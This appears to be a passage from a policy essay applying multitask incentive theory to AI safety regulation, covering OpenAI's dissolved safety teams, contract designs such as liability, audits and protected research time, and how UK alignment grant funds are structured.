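Companies have also cut alignment work for reasons that have little to do with evaluations. In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

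Computing power is easy to measure, so difficulty in checking the pledge doesn't explain its failure. OpenAI could have published how much the team received, but outsiders had no right to that information. The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the total if the company's computing power later grew tenfold.

No safety mandate explains the closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team, since the EU's AI Act did not yet apply and the 2023 US executive order did not make developers run a large testing programme. OpenAI had begun expanding its own evaluations, and in late 2023 it set up a Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks. This may have drawn resources away from Superalignment, but Leike's complaint was that products had taken priority over safety.

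This fits the earlier model with product work as a third task. In that model, a company in a close race could cut its alignment research even if it ran no evaluations.

Some of a team's work can continue elsewhere after the team ends. Leike moved to Anthropic, and 21 of the 30 people on the METR commenter's list had spent several years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic gained some of the researchers who left OpenAI, but they lost any influence they had over OpenAI's models.

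OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff repeatedly since then. In October 2024, it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI. In February 2026, it disbanded Mission Alignment, a small group that had promoted the company's stated purpose to staff and the public. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving in July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. The merger may help safety researchers influence how OpenAI builds its models, or make it easier for managers to move them to other work.

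Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, covered a report that a restructuring had ended OpenAI's Preparedness team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* had reported that this happened in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team affects how well the multitask model fits the company. Preparedness did the kind of work that the new laws require companies to document, and California's law had been in force for six months by July. A company shifting its effort from unmeasurable to documentable work should have kept that team. If OpenAI disbanded it, commercial pressure looks like the better explanation for the loss of both Preparedness and the company's best-known alignment team, although other staff could still carry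 out the required assessments. If Preparedness survived, OpenAI has kept its evaluators and lost that alignment team, as the multitask model would predict.

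## Contract designs that protect unmeasured work

Policymakers have remedies other than repeal if a safety mandate displaces unmeasured work. Holmström and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage one task by making competing tasks less attractive, through job design, work rules and ownership as well as pay. Later economists added other kinds of contract. Eight of these designs could apply to AI developers, although several require judgments that the regulator may be unable to make.

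### Weaker rewards for measured work

In the multitask model, the best reward for a measured task is lower the more that task displaces other valuable work. A regulator could apply this by requiring fewer evaluations. Cutting the fine would achieve little if the fine still exceeded the cost of complying. Anthropic made a similar choice for itself when it replaced binding commitments with nonbinding goals.

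But developers who test only because the law requires it will stop. In the earlier example where unmeasured work is worth three times as much as measured work, abolishing a floor of 1 raises a conscientious developer's benefit to the public by 0.18 but lowers an indifferent developer's from 1 to 0. Abolition would therefore make the public safer on average only if more than about 85% of developers, weighted by how dangerous their models are, were conscientious.

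Weak rewards also leave unmeasured work far below the ideal amount. Closing that gap would require encouraging unmeasured work directly, such as with grants or prizes, or using one of the other designs.

### Separate jobs for testers and theorists

Holmström and Milgrom also consider an employer who divides many small tasks between two equally able workers. They find that only one worker should be responsible for each task, because rewarding a worker for a task exposes them to luck in how well they appear to do it, and sharing the task would expose both workers to that risk. One worker should get all the easily measured tasks, and the other should get the rest. The employer can then reward measured work strongly without drawing anyone away from work that is hard to measure. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks gets weaker rewards and a lighter load.

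Suppose a tester and a theorist are each content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage, and their combined weekly work is worth $500 times the square root of the product of testing hours and theory hours, or $20,000. Beyond 40 hours, the first extra hour costs a worker $10 in effort, the second $20, and so on. A bonus of $200 an hour for testing leads the tester to work 60 hours, while the theorist, who does no testing, still works 40. Their work is then worth about $24,500, and after subtracting $2,100 for the tester's extra effort, the net gain is about $2,400. If each person's job included both testing and theory, the same bonus would lead both to abandon theory, and their work would be worth nothing.

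An AI safety rule could protect unmeasured work by having outside evaluators run the required tests, which would leave the developer's researchers free to do that work. The EU code does this only in part, because it also requires developers to run their own tests.

Outside evaluators still need the developer's staff to prepare the right versions of a model, explain its tools and answer questions about odd results. If this takes an hour of researchers' time for every five hours of outside testing, the displacement rate in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.08. Unmeasured work would then have to be worth more than 12.5 times as much as testing before the requirement did harm. This is a large improvement, but it depends on the evaluators not hiring staff away from the developer's theory group.

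Holmström and Milgrom warn that an employer can't always separate tasks. A production worker can always work faster by taking less care, so the employer can't assign the care to someone else. Evaluation has the same difficulty, because it includes deciding which behaviours to look for, and that work is hard to measure. An outside firm paid for each completed test has a reason to skimp on that work, so the multitask problem may move from the developer to the evaluator.

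Separating the jobs also has a drawback when people learn from doing both. The result comes from a version of the model in which all tasks compete equally for attention and none makes another easier. A theorist who never runs an evaluation may miss an unusual transcript that would have suggested a new idea. People may also value variety. In the main numerical example, the tasks compete only partly and people tire of each one separately. Two generalists on the best reward of 0.2 produce a combined surplus of 5.11, while a tester on a reward of 1 and an unrewarded theorist produce 3.63.

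Working in Anthropic's offices lets METR's evaluators learn from the company's researchers, but also makes it harder for the evaluators to be independent and takes up more of the researchers' time.

### Protected research time

An employer can also forbid activities that compete with the work it wants. Holmström and Milgrom assume that banning an activity is easier than limiting it, which is why many offices ban personal telephone calls instead of restricting them to 2% of working hours.

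Suppose an hour of an employee's main job is worth $100 to the employer, and the employee values a side project at $400 times the square root of the hours spent on it. If the main job pays a commission of $25 an hour, the employee spends 64 hours on the side project. The project is then worth $3,200 to the employee, but the employer loses $6,400 of work, so a ban makes sense. At a commission of $80, the employee spends only 6.25 hours on the project. It is then worth $1,000 to the employee and the employer loses $625 of work, so the employer should allow it. Where performance is hard to measure, commissions have to be low and bans become more useful. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that this explains some of the rigid rules of bureaucracies.

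Research on American electronics firms found that they tended to use their own sales staff, rather than independent agents, where each person's sales were hard to measure. One possible reason is that a company can stop its employees from selling other companies' products during working hours.

For alignment research, a rule could require a developer to name a group of researchers who do no product work, compliance work or required testing. An inspector could check this from work assignments without judging anyone's ideas.

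If a company protects some researchers from measured work, someone else has to do that work. Suppose a developer has ten researchers like the agent in the numerical example, and the law requires ten units of measured work. If each does one unit, each also does 0.60 units of unmeasured work, for a total of 6. If the company protects four of them from measured work, those four do 1 unit of unmeasured work each, but the other six must do 1.67 units of measured work each, and their unmeasured work falls to 0.33 units each. The total is still 6. Protected time helps in this example only if the company hires more testers or takes time from product work. It might also help if theorists do better work when nobody interrupts them, an effect the model doesn't include.

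A ban can also exclude useful activities. In the model, the employer may be right to ban a side project that is more valuable than one it allows, because the employee would be tempted to spend too long on it. Theorists might learn a lot from occasionally working on a product, but a rule that is easy to enforce would probably forbid it. A rule also can't make people use protected time well. A company that wanted to do the minimum to comply could give the protected time to its least productive researchers and leave them alone.

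### An informed judge and a long relationship

Managers often reward work that they could not measure well enough to satisfy a court. At Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker known for its steep piece rates, about half of a worker's pay in a typical year came from a bonus based on managers' opinions of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) uses this example to introduce a model of subjective evaluation, in which a reward depends on an informed judge's opinion.

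In their model, the firm and the worker can both see how much the worker contributed, but no court can. The firm promises a bonus for good work. After the work is done, it can save money by claiming that the work was poor. The worker would never trust it again, so the firm keeps its promise only if

(yearly profit with trust − yearly profit without it) / r ≥ the bonus,

where r is the firm's discount rate, or how much less it values money a year from now. Baker and colleagues give a numerical case in which the ideal bonus is 1. A firm with a discount rate of 5% can credibly promise all of it. At 7% it can promise only 0.89, and at 10% it can't credibly promise any bonus.

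A chance that the relationship will end has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If the firm discounts the future at 5% a year and the relationship also has a 5% chance of ending each year, the effective rate is (0.05 + 0.05)/0.95, or about 10.5%, so nobody should believe the promise.

This is a problem for regulators. Suppose an official promises lighter testing duties to any developer whose alignment research impresses a panel of experts. A developer does the research, and then an incident at another company alarms the public. The official is now under pressure to impose the full duties on everyone. Elections and staff turnover also make it likely that someone else will be in charge when the reward is due.

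Better tests can make such promises more or less credible. If a firm could do well using the objective measure alone, it loses little by breaking its promise, and Baker and colleagues show that no subjective bonus can be sustained once the objective measure is accurate enough. If the objective measure is too poor to support a profitable relationship alone, improving it makes the relationship more valuable and allows a larger subjective bonus. Tests of AI models seem to be this poor, because few people think that test results alone could show that a very capable model is safe. If so, improving the tests could also help a regulator reward good judgement.

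The model's main version assumes that the judge sees the worker's contribution accurately, which is the hardest condition to meet for conceptual research. A panel's opinion would be somewhat informative, but experts can all make the same mistake, as the physicists who believed in the aether did. The person best placed to judge is often the head of the developer's own safety team, who sees the work every day but is not independent. An outside expert who spends years with the same few companies may become friendly with them. An official who relies on that expert's opinion to penalize a developer will also have to defend that opinion in court.

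The EU code already allows some subjective evaluation, since officials can object to a weak argument that a model's risks are acceptable. It would be a small step to tell developers that a persuasive argument will spare them some routine tests.

### Audits as a prize for good results

A regulator that can't afford to examine every company's research might examine it only at companies that have done well on something easier to measure. *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 1999) shows that such selective audits can turn competing tasks into complements.

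Suppose that only developers that meet a demanding testing standard get an audit of their alignment research. Passing the audit is worth 100 to the developer, perhaps through fewer reporting duties, and failing it is worth −20. If the developer's research has only a 10% chance of passing, an audit is worth −8 on average, so the developer has no reason to try to qualify for one. With a 50% chance, an audit is worth 40 on average, which gives the developer a reason to work hard on the tests. Better test results also make improving the research more valuable, because they raise the chance of getting an audit. A ten-point increase in the chance of passing is worth 6 to a developer with a 50% chance of getting an audit, and 10.8 to one with a 90% chance.

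A risk-averse agent must want to be audited even though an audit is a gamble. In the 1999 paper, this requires the agent's "absolute prudence" to be more than three times its absolute risk aversion, which roughly means that its dislike of risk must fall quickly as it gets richer. The condition fails in Holmström and Milgrom's model, where an agent dislikes a given gamble equally at any level of wealth. It holds if the agent's satisfaction is proportional to money raised to a power between one half and one. A large company that hardly minds risk would accept the gamble more readily, so the condition probably matters more for individual researchers' pay.

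A later paper, *Incentives in Common Agency* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2001), applies the idea to companies that answer to both shareholders and a regulator. Shareholders reward production, and the regulator audits legal compliance only when production is high. An AI regulator could similarly audit alignment research at the developers with the most capable models. If a good audit result brought a large enough benefit, success with products would give a company a stronger reason to do alignment research as well. The benefit could be substantial. Under American sentencing guidelines, an effective compliance programme can cut a convicted company's fine by as much as 80%.

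Sinclair-Desgagné mentions an experiment with a similar scheme for industrial safety in Delaware and Pennsylvania, and calls the first results promising but gives no figures. *Environmental Auditing in Management Systems and Public Policy* (Sinclair-Desgagné and Gabel, 1997) considers pay that depends partly on an environmental audit, and finds that pay should vary over a wider range when an audit takes place.

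Selective auditing makes inspection cheaper, but it doesn't help auditors judge work they couldn't otherwise assess. It would suit research that an expert with full access could check for soundness in a few weeks, such as an interpretability experiment. If auditors can't tell good conceptual research from bad, the result of an audit won't depend on the research's quality, and the developer gains nothing by improving it.

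Audits can also distort behaviour. Cato Institute's *Can Audits Backfire?* summarizes a study of public purchasing in Chile, where the regulations favour auctions. After an audit, officials held fewer auctions and signed more direct contracts, which reduced competition and raised prices for some products. The researchers warn that audits may backfire when auditors check two purchasing methods differently and officials can choose between them. If auditors of alignment research had a longer checklist for experiments than for theory, or the reverse, developers might switch to whichever was easier to defend.

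The scheme would be politically awkward too, because people expect inspectors to visit the worst companies. A regulator would still need ordinary penalties for developers that fail the tests, and would have to explain why it was examining the research of those that passed.

### Undisclosed weights

Companies can game a test more easily if they know how much it counts. In 1830, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they did not know which parts the examiners would choose. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models this idea with two measured tasks, where only the agent knows which one it finds easier.

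Suppose a developer has ten hours to prepare for two tests, and a unit of progress takes one hour on the first test and 1.2 hours on the second. If the regulator announces that it will pay $50 for each unit of progress on either test, the developer spends all ten hours on the first and earns $500. Suppose instead that the regulator will choose one test at random and pay $100 for each unit of progress on it. Preparing only for the first test now earns either $1,000 or nothing, while making equal progress on both guarantees about $455. A developer that dislikes risk enough will accept the lower average to avoid the chance of getting nothing.

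Ederer and colleagues find that secrecy works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task, dislikes risk strongly, and works for a principal who needs both tasks done well. It also helps if luck has little effect on the measures or affects both in the same way. Secrecy exposes the agent to extra risk, which the principal has to compensate. If the agent hardly minds risk, as may be true of a large company, an open contract is better. Secrecy may therefore work better inside a developer than between a developer and its regulator.

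An AI regulator could publish twenty evaluations and wait until the developer had finished its AI system to announce which five would count. This would stop developers from concentrating on a few famous benchmarks. But it would not protect conceptual research, because both tasks in the economic model are measurable. It could even make displacement worse. In the numerical example, if preparing for all twenty tests raised the developer's measured work from 1 to 1.5, its unmeasured work would fall from 0.60 to 0.40.

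Secrecy also conflicts with fair notice, the principle that the law should not punish people for breaking a rule they could not have known about. Ederer and colleagues note that courts often prefer vague standards to exact rules, and that legal scholars have defended vagueness as a way to discourage gaming in taxation and contracts. But a developer facing a large fine could reasonably object to a secret pass mark.

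One compromise would be to publish the tests and the pass marks and keep only the random choice among them secret. The regulator would not have to commit to the odds in advance, since the model gives the same result if the principal makes the random choice while the agent is working. Letting officials choose after seeing the results would encourage balance even more strongly, according to an earlier version of the paper, but it would also make it easier to accuse them of picking whichever test a company had failed.

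### Liability and insurance

All the designs so far reward particular tasks. A principal can instead make the agent care about the result. In Holmström and Milgrom's model of ownership, a worker both produces output and looks after an asset, such as a machine or a shop's reputation, whose change in value nobody can measure. If the employer owns the asset, any bonus for output leads the worker to neglect it, so a fixed wage is best. If the worker owns the asset, neglecting it costs the worker money, so the contract can reward output strongly, and it should, because otherwise the worker would spend too much time on the asset.

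Fast-food chains fit this pattern. When Holmström and Milgrom were writing, companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchise owners kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit, even though the restaurants were otherwise very similar.

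Liability makes an AI developer pay for harm its models might cause, much as an owner bears the losses on an asset. The developer then has a reason to do any work that makes an accident less likely, including work that no inspector can see. In the numerical example, a developer that bears the whole outcome chooses the ideal amounts of both tasks. Even a 20% stake raises its unmeasured work from 0.95 to 1.33 and the surplus from 2.53 to 3.26. By comparison, the best possible reward for measured work raises the surplus only to 2.55.

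A stake also makes a legal minimum less harmful. With a minimum of 1 and no stake, the developer does 0.60 units of unmeasured work. With the same minimum and a 20% stake, it does 1.00, slightly more than it would have done with no law. A stake of about 18% is needed to offset the displacement completely.

A developer's stake can't exceed what it is able to pay. If a company worth $500 billion caused a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, it would lose at most 5% of the total, so in the example its unmeasured work under the floor would rise only from 0.60 to 0.70. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. No one could enforce liability after a catastrophe that left no functioning courts. For smaller harms, victims still have to prove which developer's model was responsible, perhaps years after the research that might have prevented the harm.

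Insurance could increase the amount a developer can pay. A fully insured company has less reason to be careful, but its insurer has money at stake and can monitor customers, charge careful ones less, or refuse cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when these efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Insurers have sometimes written safety codes and paid for safety research, but they have also charged too little for cover to win customers, or encouraged customers to meet requirements superficially and hide information.

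Unlike regulators, insurers can act on their opinion of a developer by raising its price, without first proving that opinion to a court. An insurer that employed good alignment researchers could charge a developer more if they found its reasoning weak. Insurance could then provide a subjective evaluation from an evaluator who loses money by being wrong. But if the insurer bases its prices on a checklist of evaluations, it recreates the multitask problem.

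Trout doubts that the right kind of insurance will appear without a law. He recommends a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude, and would bar developers from insuring themselves through companies they own. Ideally, a single specialized insurer would cover the few leading developers, who would own it jointly. Such an insurer might help conceptual research in particular. Trout notes that companies do too little safety research partly because their rivals also benefit from it. An insurer covering all the rivals would gain from research that made any of them safer, so it would have a reason to pay for it.

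It is unclear how such an insurer could set its prices, since there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Holmström and Milgrom's model also favours ownership when the asset's value is fairly predictable, which is not true of catastrophic harm. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the subject, though the company did not fund the research.

### People who care about the mission

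Researchers who want AI to be safe will do some unmeasured work whatever the contract rewards. Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* models an organization whose workers may value its success for its own sake. A worker's effort equals the bonus for success plus the value the worker places on success. If workers have no better offers elsewhere, the best bonus is half the difference between the employer's valuation and the worker's, or zero if the worker values success at least as much as the employer does.

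For example, suppose the employer values success at 0.6. The best bonus for a worker who cares only about money is 0.3, which gives a 30% chance of success. For a worker who also values success at 0.2, the best bonus falls to 0.2, but the chance of success rises to 40%. The employer's expected gain after paying the bonus rises from 0.09 to 0.16. Smaller bonuses also draw less effort away from unmeasured work.

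The gain depends on workers and employers sharing a mission. Besley and Ghatak therefore see a benefit in having many organizations with different missions, so that people can choose one that fits their own. This applies to alignment researchers, who disagree about which research matters. Someone who believes in formal theory may do excellent work at an institute devoted to it but be frustrated at a company that values experiments.

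Shared motivation has a drawback, because people who join for one mission may resist changing it. A theory group that hired only believers in its approach might be slow to abandon it when it stopped producing results. New leaders with different priorities can also demotivate the staff. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers left after deciding that the company had put products first, which suggests that hiring committed people protects unmeasured work only while leaders share their aims.

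A regulator can't order a company to hire motivated people, but it could make them harder to dismiss, as the whistleblower rules partly do, or at least avoid rules that drive them away. Besley and Ghatak treat motivation as fixed, so their model can't show whether formal rules weaken it.

In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated parts of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment on minimum requirements four times, with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that control makes some people less generous, but the effect was usually too small to cancel the benefits of control. A legal minimum for evaluations may therefore annoy some researchers without being counterproductive.

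The evidence on pay is less clear. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Weibel and colleagues, which found that financial incentives reduce performance on interesting tasks, presumably including alignment theory for the people who do it. A later meta-analysis by Irsova finds that, after correcting for publication bias, incentives improve performance in laboratory experiments only weakly on average. This could mean that pay has little effect on anyone, or that it encourages some people and discourages others. These studies mostly concern short-term payments to individuals, whereas a testing mandate affects researchers at an AI company for years but does not directly change their pay, and many of them may agree with its purpose.

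### What the regulator would need to know

The designs differ widely in how much a regulator must know about research. Subjective evaluation requires the most knowledge, and liability requires the least because a court looks at the harm rather than the work that might have prevented it.

| Design | What the regulator must know or judge | Effect on work that nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker rewards | How much research the tests displace, what it is worth, and which developers would test anyway | Reduces displacement, but gives no reason to do more |
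| Separate jobs | Which tests outsiders can run without much help from the developer's researchers | Frees researchers' time |
| Protected time | Who works on what, and who has taken over their other duties | Protects the hours, but not how people use them |
| Subjective evaluation | Whether research is good before anyone can test its conclusions | Rewards it only if the judge is competent and trusted |
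| Audits after good results | How to assess research thoroughly at a few companies, and how large a prize they would want | None, though it encourages work that experts can check at a high cost |
| Undisclosed weights | How to run every test it might choose, and how much developers dislike risk | None, or more displacement |
| Liability and insurance | What harm occurred, who caused it and how much they can pay | Rewards it up to the limit of what the developer can lose |
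| Hiring for the mission | Which rules would drive committed researchers away | Sustains it while leaders share the mission |

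## Paying for research whose results cannot be specified in advance

If a law cannot make developers do unmeasurable work, a government or charity can pay for it directly. It could fund theorists at universities or nonprofits, who would be separate from the people who run required tests. But the funder is then a principal too, and it can't describe in advance the result it wants to buy. It may also struggle to tell a researcher who tried a hard idea and failed from one who did very little.

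### Manso's model of exploration

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models an agent who works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the agent can use a familiar method with a known chance of success (exploitation), try a new method with an unknown chance of success (exploration), or shirk. The principal sees only the successes and failures.

Suppose a researcher has two periods and a familiar method that succeeds half the time. A new method has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, it succeeds 80% of the time, and if not, it never succeeds. Its chance of success in the first period is 40%. A success would prove that the method is sound, so the researcher could use it again with an 80% chance of success. After a failure, the researcher would return to the familiar method. Trying the new method first produces an average of 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5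 = 1.02 successes, compared with 1.00 from using the familiar method twice.

A researcher who wants as many successes as possible to count will respond to the funder's rules as follows.

| Funder's rule | Successes that count if exploring | With the familiar method |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything and tolerate failure | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| End the grant after an early failure | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Count only the second period | 0.62 | 0.50 |

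Researchers who explore fail more often at first, so ending a grant after a failure hurts them more. Ignoring first-period results makes exploring much more attractive because early failures no longer count against the researcher.

A longer horizon also favors exploration. Over five periods, exploring first produces an average of 2.88 successes, compared with 2.50 without exploring, because the researcher can use a good discovery for longer. The gain is larger still if other people can use the discovery. If nine colleagues could adopt the new method in the second period, one person's exploring would give the group an average of 0.1 fewer successes in the first period and 1.2 more in the second. Rival AI developers can similarly use each other's published safety research, which is one reason for a public body to pay for it.

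Tolerance can also protect people who do nothing, so the funder also needs a reward. Suppose work costs the researcher 1 per period with either method, and a researcher who shirks still succeeds a quarter of the time. Manso's formulas then give the cheapest contract that makes the researcher explore.

| Results | Chance if exploring | Chance with the familiar method | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 32% | 25% | 6.67 |
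| Success, then failure | 8% | 25% | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 30% | 25% | 4.00 |
| Two failures | 30% | 25% | 0 |

The two middle rows each contain one success, but the contract pays only for the late one. An early success that does not last suggests that the researcher stayed with the familiar method. This contract costs the funder an average of 3.33. Paying 4 for every success would also lead the researcher to explore but would cost an average of 4.08.

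If the new idea is less likely to succeed, the best contract may pay for failure. In Manso's own base case, the new method has a 30% chance of success at first and a 70% chance after a success. An explorer is 1.4 times as likely to fail early as someone using the familiar method, so an early failure is evidence of having explored. With the same costs of working, the best contract pays 0.67 for an early failure. Exploring produces only 0.86 successes over two periods, fewer than the familiar method would, so a funder would want it only if the discovery could be used for longer or by more people.

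A grant funder has to commit to the whole arrangement at the start, because a series of short contracts cannot do as well and in some cases cannot induce exploration at all. The researcher also needs prompt feedback to know whether to continue exploring or return to the familiar method. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also encourages the familiar method.

Researchers must also believe that the funder will tolerate failure. Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches for experiments and gave the team a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader said they were trying to win acceptance within the bank and feared that too many failures would prevent it.

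Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* reports a laboratory experiment in which tolerating early failure and rewarding later success led to more innovation and better performance than either a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand, so they could tell from their profits whether a new strategy had worked.

Conceptual alignment research often lacks a clear signal of success. Manso's model assumes that both parties can recognize a success by the end, but a theorist and a funder may still disagree after five years about whether an argument was good. The funder can copy the tolerance for early failure in Manso's contract, but can't reliably pay the late reward. The resulting contract is close to Holmström and Milgrom's fixed wage, which works only if the researcher wants to do the work anyway.

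### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence on tolerant funding comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity, had appointed as investigators. The institute funds people instead of projects. It appointed them for five years, usually renewed the appointment at least once, and withdrew support gradually if it decided to stop. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder, typically gave shorter grants for specified projects and was less forgiving at renewal.

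The study compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but did not become investigators, and who typically relied on NIH grants. It gave more weight to prize winners whose careers most resembled those of the investigators before their appointment. It then compared how each group's output changed over time, so that a lasting difference in talent would not count as an effect of the funding.

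Appointment as an investigator raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also produced more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before, and moved further from their earlier topics. Manso's model predicts this increase in both hits and failures. But the institute also gave its investigators generous budgets, and people who publish more papers tend to have more hits and more failures anyway.

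Selection is a harder problem, because the institute was looking for scientists on the verge of important work, and its judges could consider unpublished results and their own impressions of a candidate. Matching on past publications can't correct for that. If the judges chose well, some of the investigators would have outperformed the prize winners even on NIH grants. The study is good evidence that choosing such people and then leaving them alone works well, but weaker evidence that the same terms would improve other scientists' research.

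Finding similar people in alignment theory would be harder. A panel can usually judge a biologist by published experiments that other laboratories could repeat, but an alignment theorist's record may consist mainly of arguments that some colleagues find persuasive.

### What the current funds pay for

The largest recent public fund for alignment research is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the fund would also offer computing resources from Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions". The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced the first 60 grants. A government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*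 (2026), puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

More than 800 teams applied for funding, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 for relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and team strength, and helped those teams improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. About one applicant in thirteen succeeded, and the average award was around £450,000.

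Some of the grants clearly fund theory, although the announcement does not separate conceptual from experimental work. The funded fields include mathematics, learning theory and economics. Of the three projects the announcement describes in detail, one is mainly theoretical. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and control over what an AI system remembers could shape its behaviour. In the other two, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system designed to be safe from the start, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a more predictable way to train models.

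It is too early to judge the results. Most grants were expected to last between six months and two years, with one year as the default, so many of the projects should still be running in December 2026.

In February, the government promised a second round of the fund for the summer. By August, the institute wrote on its page for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A theorist who had planned several years of work around a second award would have faced the lack of commitment that Manso warns about.

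A larger British programme, Safeguarded AI, has moved away from its original plan. It aims to give mathematical assurance that AI systems are safe to use. The programme has £59 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI – Cybersecurity*, and is part of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government created to fund ambitious research. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on the foundations of this assurance, such as Nicola Gambino's study at the University of Manchester of how to give a unified meaning to different mathematical descriptions of a system. Much of this theory is not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because other mathematicians can check a proof.

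In June 2025, ARIA was looking for a single team to lead the next phase of the programme's machine-learning work, with a budget of £18 million (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025). Later that year it shifted its efforts from this work to the mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has concentrated since May 2026 on those tools and their use in cybersecurity, in response to rapid advances in AI. Teams can now apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security products, which AI tools will verify and a separate team will try to break into.

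ARIA's change of plan is defensible in Manso's terms, since exploring is valuable because you can switch when new information arrives. But the programme also moved towards results that are easier to demonstrate, as a product that resists attack is easier to explain to a minister than an unfinished theory.

Industry funding can be even more concentrated on tests. AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The projects in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* include a benchmark, an evaluation of whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, and an evaluation of the agents' cybersecurity risks. These projects are useful, but mandates already encourage this kind of work.

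### Whether grant panels favour measurable work

Grant rules can recreate the multitask problem before any research begins. In its *Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK AI Security Institute asked applicants to include their deliverables, a timeline and their five most relevant previous outputs in their first submission. It also asked for "clear, tangible outputs". A researcher who wanted a year to think about why an alignment method might fail could promise to write a paper, but could not promise that it would answer the question.

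The payment terms are also the reverse of what Manso recommends. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, grantees receive payment monthly in arrears, after submitting milestone reports, and get an advance only in exceptional cases. When the project ends, staff check whether it achieved all the agreed outcomes. A researcher who discovers in the third month that the original idea was wrong has made progress, but may find it safer to produce the promised results than to change direction.

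Suppose one project has a 90% chance of producing a result worth 1, and another has a 10% chance of producing a result worth 20. The second is worth more than twice as much on average (2 against 0.9), but a cautious panel that mainly scored the chance of delivering the promised output would always choose the first. The panel would also have a better record, because about nine in ten of its projects would succeed instead of one in ten.

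The Alignment Project has some protection against this. Its criteria ask for originality beyond incremental improvements, and *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the institute deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. Funders in the coalition can score proposals by their own criteria, so an idea that one dislikes may still appeal to another. Grantees can also discuss their ideas with the institute's alignment researchers, who could provide the feedback Manso considers essential. An adviser who understands the work could agree to sensible changes in the milestones. Public bodies still have good reason to ask for reports, since some applicants would otherwise take the money and do little.

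Applying takes time too, though probably not enough to undermine the fund. If each of 800 applicants spent two days on the short first form, and each of the 101 shortlisted teams spent 20 days on its full proposal, they would have used about 16 person-years. At £100,000 per researcher per year, £27 million would pay for 270 person-years. The two-stage process keeps the total down because most unsuccessful applicants never had to write a full proposal.

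A fund could instead follow the Howard Hughes model and choose people. Twenty theorists at £150,000 a year each for five years would cost £15 million, the same amount the Alignment Project started with. That would be a big change for the field, since the 2025 staff count found only about a dozen people at organizations devoted mainly to theory. But the judges would need to choose well, because mistakes would last for five years. They would probably also know many of the candidates personally. Bengio, for example, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and founded one of its grantees. That does not imply he influenced the award, but such overlaps are hard to avoid when few people understand the subject.

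### Spending quotas

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

A quota avoids one weakness of an evaluation mandate, because it leaves the developer free to choose which safety work to do. If a company had to spend more on safety than it could usefully spend on tests, it might give the rest to its theorists. But a quota measures spending, and a company can reclassify its spending much faster than it can change its research.

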